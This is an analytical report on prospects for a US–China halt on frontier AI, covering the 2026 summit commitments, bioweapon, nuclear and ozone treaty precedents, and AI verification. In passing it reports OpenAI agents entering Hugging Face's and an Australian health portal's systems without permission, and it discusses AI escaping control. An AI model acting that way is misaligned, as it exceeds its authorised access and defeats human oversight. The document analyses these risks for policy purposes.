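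The strongest evidence that China would not stop is Chatham House's judgment that it cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. If that is right, China would refuse to provide the most direct proof that it had stopped. However, it might refuse because it fears spying rather than because it wants to race, and the United States has not offered China such access to American laboratories either.

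### How each looks from the other's capital

Chinese officials can point out that the United States has most of the world's AI compute, publicly rejects international rules, says that winning is what matters, and tightened its chip controls three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the tighter controls.

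Officials in Washington can point out that China dismisses warnings about AI as fearmongering, resists outside inspection and, by the American account, copies American models on an industrial scale. This description is mostly accurate, but it leaves out the possibility that China is reacting to what it sees the United States doing.

Chatham House gives a simpler explanation for the American position. The United States has most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them on its own whenever it chooses, so it has no incentive to accept limits through an agreement. This reasoning applies to harms that American companies might cause, but not to harms from a Chinese programme, which American law cannot reach. A government would have to take the danger from foreign programmes seriously before it considered an agreement worth the limits it would impose.

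### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that AI became a subject of formal talks shortly before the September summit, when American and Chinese officials discussed it during trade consultations. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

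At the September summit, the United States and China committed to holding a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and setting up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical but give the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference hardly matters for talks, but in a treaty the choice of term could decide whether an obligation covered all advanced AI or only systems far beyond human ability.

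| Commitment | What the two sides would do | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Topics, participants and any expected result |
| Incident channel (September) | Contact each other about AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and how much each side must disclose |
| Military understanding (November, reported by Bessent) | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Which decisions, how much involvement, and how anyone would check |

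None of these three commitments limits the training, size or capability of any AI system, so both countries could honor them all and still develop AI as fast as they can.

#### The incident channel

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Specialists interviewed by VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, suggested different answers.

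Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She said anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

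The threshold could determine whether the channel is used at all. Triolo's test would probably cover the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents entered an American company's systems without permission. Chan's test might not, since nobody reported harm as serious as a hospital closing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That breach happened outside the United States and China, but either government might want to know about it.

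Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. Without these, a government might learn about an accident from the news, too late to warn anyone. The channel is therefore one case where a national rule would directly support an international agreement.

A channel for reporting AI incidents to each other could help the United States and China avoid a war started by mistake. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, a quick admission might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. The channel would do much less to show that either country had stopped building dangerous AI, because each side would report only the accidents it knew about and chose to disclose.

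#### The Shenzhen meeting and the military understanding

Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. China's foreign ministry said both presidents called for cooperation on AI, but it did not describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most substantial reported result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the decision to launch a large operation.

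VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult in any case, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision, and an outside observer could not easily tell that officer from one who had thought about it.

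Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI. The American military has the same incentive, since a side that waits for human approval may act more slowly than one that does not.

The understanding extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It's encouraging that the principle appears to have survived and grown under Biden's successor. But both governments had their own reasons to keep machines away from such decisions, so they gave up little by agreeing, far less than they would by halting frontier AI.

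#### The December G20

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

The G20 summit in Miami was an unpromising place to agree on AI limits. Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States, as host, had asked the G20 not to govern AI and had cut back the rest of the agenda. The two presidents also had urgent trade business, because their tariff truce ran only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) explains in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that the governments might first build trust on easier subjects, such as farm trade, before taking on AI and chips.

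Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship could support. In his view, America is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

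### Money, public opinion and scientists

Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48% to $98 billion in 2025, and that private AI investment in the United States reached $110 billion. The two figures may not count the same things. Large budgets are also consistent with both a government that would stop if its rival did and one that would not, because a state that fears its rival will spend heavily too.

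How the two countries use the money is more informative. The Daily Jagran describes American companies as focused on frontier models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and China as focused on affordable open models and on putting AI into factories and robots. This overstates the difference, since DeepSeek also says it wants to build AGI. Still, if the Chinese government expected one model to give it dominance over its rivals, it would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models for those rivals to download.

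China's chip purchases also do not look like those of a state that puts speed in AI above everything else. Such a state would buy every chip it could get, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI progress now in return for independence from American suppliers later. That suggests distrust more than haste, although Beijing could also be preparing for a long race.

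#### Surveys

Americans are much warier of AI than their government is. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute had an interest in the result, and it did not ask what America should do if China carried on, in which case some of the 64% would probably change their answer.

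In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People who like AI products can also want limits on superintelligence, so the poll is weak evidence of whether Chinese people would support a joint halt. The Chinese government could probably agree to one without consulting the public.

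AI researchers disagree about whether AI progress should slow down. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the pace at the time, and about 38% chose faster. The survey is three years old and did not show whether Chinese and American researchers would slow down if those in the other country did.

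#### Joint statements

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on the dangers of AI more easily than their governments have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI. They said, for example, that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 all three signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

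These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can describe the danger in the same terms, which negotiators would need to do. The signatories chose to sign because they were already worried, so they do not represent their profession. They also cannot commit their governments to an agreement.

### Whether a crisis has to come first

Chatham House thinks lasting cooperation on AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become more politically damaging than coordinating. It says rivalry is only part of the reason, because governments also disagree about basic facts, public trust in scientific institutions has fallen, and AI companies control most of the information about their own models. Negotiators cannot agree on limits without a shared assessment of the risk, or enforce them if they keep disputing whether anyone has broken them.

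Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, takes nearly the opposite view and asks what is so difficult about coordinating. She notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and that they are among the most powerful and capable people in the world. If they together decided they wanted a mutual pause, she doubts they would fail to get the necessary people to cooperate or to work out how to police it. The necessary people include China's leader, but she asks whether anyone has established that reason or incentives couldn't persuade him.

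Her post is mostly questions, some of which have answers. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump played down the idea and the Chinese government attacked it. But this was a poor test of her suggestion, because Amodei did not go to Beijing with his main competitors and an offer China might want.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Grace argues that coordination would be feasible if the people in charge wanted it, and Chatham House explains why they do not want it yet. A government that feared AI could follow Grace's advice today even if it distrusted its rival, but one that thinks AI is almost entirely good would first need a reason to change its mind.

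Within about two months of the Hugging Face attack in 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. The timing does not prove that the attack caused the agreement, and the channel lets the two countries discuss accidents without limiting the systems that cause them. On this evidence, a halt would require a much worse crisis than the incidents of 2026.

Waiting for a crisis is risky because if the first major one is a loss of control, people may not be able to recover from it. A smaller disaster could also push the countries further apart, especially if each blamed the other's AI or decided that it needed stronger AI for its own defence. Chatham House finds that no international institution yet looks well suited to managing a global AI crisis. So building channels and testing methods now makes sense even if Chatham House is right that governments will not accept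 real limits until later.

### Other states and the United Nations

Most other governments are not pressing the United States and China to stop. Chatham House finds that many developing countries care more about access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power than about strict rules, and that middle powers have become less keen on regulation because they fear being shut out of frontier technology. The EU now puts more emphasis on competitiveness. Britain's government promised AI regulation but has concentrated on attracting American investment.

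India similarly has a huge number of AI users but depends on other countries for advanced chips and the most powerful models. Its government has budgeted 10,372 crore rupees, a little over $1 billion, for a national AI programme. The Daily Jagran reports that the government supports international collaboration on safety but prefers flexible governance to strict, uniform rules.

On 15 November India joined the United States and eight other countries in signing a declaration on secure technology and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the others as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect sensitive technology, not to limit AI development. A group of countries that controls chips could later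 help enforce limits on countries outside it. But neither Taiwan, where TSMC is based, nor the Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed the declaration. Beijing also has good reason to see the initiative as another attempt to contain China.

The United Nations has the widest membership but very little power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all countries. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can order a country to stop a training run.

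Chatham House says the UN generally cannot override its member states on technology, lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and has suffered spending cuts. The UN also works by consensus, so negotiators tend to weaken a text until nobody objects. The United States has damaged the system further by withdrawing from several international bodies, while China has strengthened its own parallel institutions.

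The scientific panel could still help with the disagreement over facts. Governments are more likely to accept an assessment written by experts from many countries than one from an American company or a Chinese ministry. If the panel concluded that a particular kind of AI research was dangerous, American and Chinese officials who wanted a deal could start from its assessment. But the presidents could ignore it, and Trump's administration has said it will not accept global governance of AI.

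## What arms and environmental agreements did about states that refused or cheated

Other technologies also provide evidence about how rivals respond to restraint. Governments have banned biological weapons, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These cases differ in whether anyone held back first, whether others followed, what the agreement added, and what happened to states that refused or cheated.

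### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American research to defensive work such as immunization. US State Department historians call the decision unilateral and say Nixon hoped it would help win Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a statement to Congress by the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg.

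Thierer argues that no major power will restrain itself while its adversaries are building up. The United States did so under Nixon when it gave up biological weapons, but it could do without them. Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and they feared that a cheap biological arsenal would mainly help poorer states.

Britain, which had also abandoned its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Nearly 190 countries now belong to it.

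#### The programme behind the treaty

The Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has undertaken. It involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's book on its history.

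The work took place at 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. Seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order from Moscow. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. Leitenberg notes that these weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

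In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise without inspectors. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

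The United States and Britain then pressed Moscow to end the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American experts into its military laboratories. Negotiations over the visits continued until 1996 and then stopped, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

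Aid achieved more than pressure did. American and European funding to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work gave outsiders access to them, and Leitenberg says this access provided assurance that the work there was legitimate. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators spent several years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

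#### Why the Soviet Union cheated

American deception may have made matters worse. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its work. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages ended by midyear.

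Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the false stories may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both could be right, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still choose its weapons based on what it believed about its rival.

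If the Soviet Union kept its programme mainly out of distrust, inspections might have helped by showing its leaders that the American programme was over. Soviet intelligence never located an American programme between 1971 and 1992, yet the Soviet one continued. This suggests that the Soviet programme's military and scientific backers wanted the weapons for their own sake. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a failed search by spies is much less reassuring than one by inspectors with a right of access.

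The case counts against the idea that a leader's halt slows its followers. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work visible in the American programme before 1969, and the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions. The Soviet Union could use that American work for two decades after the United States stopped.

### Nuclear weapons

None of the early nuclear powers gave up its own weapons to discourage others from building them. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 to 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and had reason to make the danger sound urgent, so the difference between his numbers and today's does not measure what any treaty achieved.

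The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the five states that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The Loop's *Nuclear future* notes that no international system monitors the disarmament promise, although inspectors watch the non-nuclear states closely. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty partly because it preserved their position.

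Two other measures supported the inspections. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea. When South Korea and Taiwan began secret weapons work in the 1970s, American officials persuaded them to stop, in part by threatening to withdraw support. The Loop describes trust in the protection of nuclear-armed states as an important reason other states stay in the treaty.

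#### States that stayed out

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty gave nobody the right to stop them. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction, so India now buys reactor fuel abroad and still has its nuclear weapons.

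A large or strategically useful country could therefore refuse to join the treaty and wait for the penalties to be eased. Governments planning sanctions on a country that refuses an AI agreement would face the same problem, because they would have other reasons to want good relations with it.

South Africa also stayed out at first. It built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993. By the time South Africa disarmed, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. The treaty did not cause these changes, but it gave South Africa a way to prove the weapons were gone. IAEA inspectors examined the production records and found no sign that the government had hidden any material.

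#### Members that cheated

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha to check the material it had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere, including in other buildings on the same site. In 1997, after the 1991 Gulf War had exposed the programme, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives it wider rights to information and access in countries that accept the protocol. The United States and Britain made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq largely because they believed it still had weapons programmes that had in fact ended.

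Libya bought centrifuges and a nuclear bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, Western authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli, and two months later Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear weapons programme. He had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States to end years of sanctions. In 2011, rebels overthrew and killed him with NATO air support, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

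North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. The inspectors' samples soon showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactor but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. United Nations sanctions have made the country poorer but have not reversed the programme.

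*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country besides North Korea has left the treaty, and that no state has managed to build a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is accurate but slightly generous, because North Korea ran the reactor that made its first bomb material while it was still a member. Inspectors caught it more than a decade before its first test, but their report did not get other governments to agree on a response.

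#### What critics say about copying the NPT

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the main argument against a similar treaty for AI. The treaty took effect with five recognised nuclear powers, and four more countries have since acquired weapons. The article credits American power for most of the restraint since then, because allies gave up the bomb when they believed the United States would defend them. South Korea and Japan are discussing nuclear weapons again now that they are less sure of American protection. The article says the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan.

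The count is a little unfair. Israel probably had a crude weapon by 1967, before the NPT existed. Pakistan and India never joined, so their bombs show that the treaty could not restrain outsiders rather than that its members ignored it. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) draws the opposite conclusion from much the same record, that multilateral agreements can make the world safer.

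The point about protection is stronger. The United States could promise Japan that it would answer a nuclear attack on Tokyo, but it would be harder to promise an ally the same protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, which are common and often hard to trace. The Washington Free Beacon says no sensible leader would give up advanced defensive tools in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker. It also says a treaty would come too late for some dangers, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites.

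These objections apply mainly to a treaty that would take useful AI away from its members. The MIRI draft would let members keep using existing defensive tools, and its limits on training could keep the next hacking tools from becoming much more powerful.

### The problem of judging what a treaty caused

A state that does not want nuclear weapons loses little by promising not to build them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this makes the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hard to measure. Some members never wanted a bomb, while others wanted one but gave up because of the treaty. Researchers cannot reliably tell the two groups apart, because a government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to pretend that it doesn't.

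An example with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose 130 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, and another 20 have an even chance of building them whether or not they join a treaty. All 130 join, and so do 10 of the 20. On average, 5 of the 140 members (under 4%) and 5 of the 10 outsiders (50%) build a bomb, so the treaty appears very effective even though it didn't change what any state did.

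The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies, of which 6 found less proliferation among NPT members and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 they tried to correct for the selection problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with non-members that otherwise looked very similar. They estimated that a country had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14% chance inside it.

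CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. Hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But researchers cannot measure one such difference, secret nuclear ambitions, so the true effect may be much smaller than the nearly sixfold gap suggests. The evidence supports the view that the NPT restrained some of its members, but not a precise estimate of its effect.

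The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may also restrain governments whose predecessors signed it. CSIS describes a country whose new leaders want a bomb but inherit membership in the treaty. They could leave, but expelling inspectors would alert powerful rivals before the bomb was ready. An AI agreement with inspectors might similarly restrain a future American president or Chinese leader who regretted that their country had joined.

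The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. By that reasoning, compliance with the current US–China understandings on AI would be weak evidence that either government would obey a limit that went against its interests.

### The ozone layer

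In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1978 the United States banned them as propellants in most aerosol sprays, without waiting for an international agreement.

Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community, whose companies were large exporters, agreed only to cut aerosol use by 30%. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigeration, foam and solvents had offset much of the worldwide reduction. The American ban therefore delayed some of the damage, but it did not lead the other main producers to stop.

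American chemical companies that expected more rules at home had reason to want the same limits on their European competitors. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of an international agreement. National AI rules could have a similar effect if they cost American developers enough to make them want a treaty with China. So far, companies and politicians have more often used foreign competition as an argument against domestic rules.

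#### Trade measures and money

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement and later stopped selling to them too. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators.

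A country that stayed out would lose access to suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more states joined. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the threat of these restrictions mattered more than their use, because almost every country joined. Developing countries also wanted help paying for the switch to other chemicals, and in 1990 the members created a fund for this. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

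The selection problem applies here too. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had cut CFC emissions by more than the protocol required at the time. They thought these early cuts were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. Rich countries had good reason to act because skin cancer is expensive and substitutes were becoming available. The trade measures and the fund probably mattered more for countries that joined later.

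By 2022 governments had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes this year's large ozone hole partly to an unusually strong polar vortex. A NASA-affiliated scientist estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

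#### The illegal CFC-11

Members were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, by 2010. In May 2018, scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising for about five years. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2018) reported that by June, investigations by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had pointed to eight factories in China as a main source. The campaign group identified 18 companies involved in the trade.

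Matthew Rigby and colleagues then used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to locate the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), they found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and the rest could not be located with data from existing stations.

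The protocol's technical experts estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. That is much more than the extra emissions because most of the gas stays inside the foam and leaks out over decades. By one estimate, eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more unreleased CFC-11 in 2019 than before the illegal production began.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat lists price, limited supply and difficulties with the alternatives as likely reasons for the cheating. There is no public evidence that China's national government ordered it. Small factories were breaking Chinese law to save money, and the national government either didn't notice or didn't act.

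China responded quickly once other countries knew. In 2018 it reported a nationwide enforcement campaign to the other members, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. It also opened six laboratories that could test foam for banned chemicals and proposed heavier fines (Environmental Investigation Agency, 2021). By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year, to the level of 2008–2012 or slightly below, which probably prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

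Individual offenders received light penalties. In the first prosecution, a company paid a fine of 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and gave up 1.4 million yuan in profits, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*. China itself faced no trade penalty. The other members asked for more information about sources and monitoring, and asked every country to make sure its phase-out lasted.

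Nobody has fully explained what happened. Cooling Post quotes a campaigner who said China had found only three illegal production sites, which were too small to account for the estimated total. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) says the episode exposed a range of weaknesses in the protocol's institutions. In 2023 and 2024, rising emissions of two other controlled gases, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, again raised suspicions about China.

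### How well the cases apply to AI

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest for a state with nuclear weapons | Very high | Almost none | Possibly very high |
| Who can make it | Dozens of states | A few states at first, more over time | Many countries, though a few companies made most of it | The United States and China, for now |
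| Civilian benefit | None from the weapons, large from related research | Electricity and medicine | Real but replaceable | Very large, often from the same models |
| Substitutes | Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection | Other chemicals | Existing or specialised AI, for some uses |
| Visibility | Very low | High for tests and large plants, lower for small ones | High once gas reaches the air | Higher for big data centres than for models and code |

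The ozone case is the least like AI in military value. Governments gave up CFCs because other chemicals could do the same jobs affordably. A government that wants AI for cheaper medicine or better weather forecasts might accept a specialised system instead, but one that wants an advantage over its rivals has no comparable substitute. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is a limited precedent for the same reason, since he kept a nuclear arsenal that made them unnecessary.

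Both cases still count against the claim that one country's restraint achieves nothing abroad. Countries agreed on a treaty within three years of Nixon's announcement, and on another within nine years of the aerosol ban. Other causes contributed, including the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but the American government could negotiate more convincingly for a ban when it had already accepted one at home. The biological weapons case also shows that this advantage matters little if the treaty has no inspectors and the main rival wants the weapon.

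The effect of exposure also depends on who is cheating. If a Chinese or American company secretly trained a model above an agreed limit, its government might shut the project down once others exposed it, as Beijing eventually did with the foam factories. If a government ran the project, it might respond with years of denial, as Moscow did. An AI agreement would have to prepare for both cases, since measures that work on companies, such as fines and licences, would not work on a ministry of defence.

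Frontier AI most resembles nuclear technology. Both have high military value and civilian uses, and both need an ingredient that few suppliers can provide, which is enriched uranium for nuclear technology and advanced chips for AI. The comparison works best if the United States and China jointly try to keep everyone else from building dangerous AI. It works much less well for limits on the two countries themselves, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons.

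American and Soviet arms limits are a better guide to a deal between the two leading AI states. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side but allowed several warheads on each missile, and both sides then added thousands of warheads. A cap on training compute has a similar weakness, because better algorithms can produce more capable AI within the cap, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

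Exemptions can also cause problems in environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because its negotiators expected this use to decline and assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Instead, use grew 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes. Down To Earth reports an estimate that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. An AI agreement that exempted military systems or narrow scientific models would depend on similar guesses about a technology that changes much faster.

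A treaty on AI might also need a much lower failure rate than the NPT. If the NPT helped keep the number of nuclear powers at nine instead of 20, most people would call it a success, because a few additional arsenals have not yet led to nuclear war. States can deter a nuclear-armed holdout by threatening to retaliate. Retaliation would not work against an AI that had escaped its makers' control, so one escape could defeat the purpose of the whole agreement. Leaders who believed in this danger would have a stronger reason to comply than they ever had with nuclear weapons.

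## Whether a hidden AI programme could be detected in time

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for 17 years before a defector revealed its scale. A hidden AI project could finish much sooner, so an AI agreement would need better ways of finding one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It concludes that inspectors must check both that a state uses its declared data centres as it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. The first task is easier, because inspectors can visit declared chips, measure what they do or have them switched off.

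Inspectors can prove a violation by finding undeclared chips, but they cannot prove that a state has none, however many searches they make. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this problem among the main challenges. Another is the trade-off between transparency and security, since whatever a state shows inspectors might help a rival copy its models or attack its data centres.

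### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Very few factories make advanced chips, whereas a data centre can be almost anywhere, and several linked sites can increasingly work as one.

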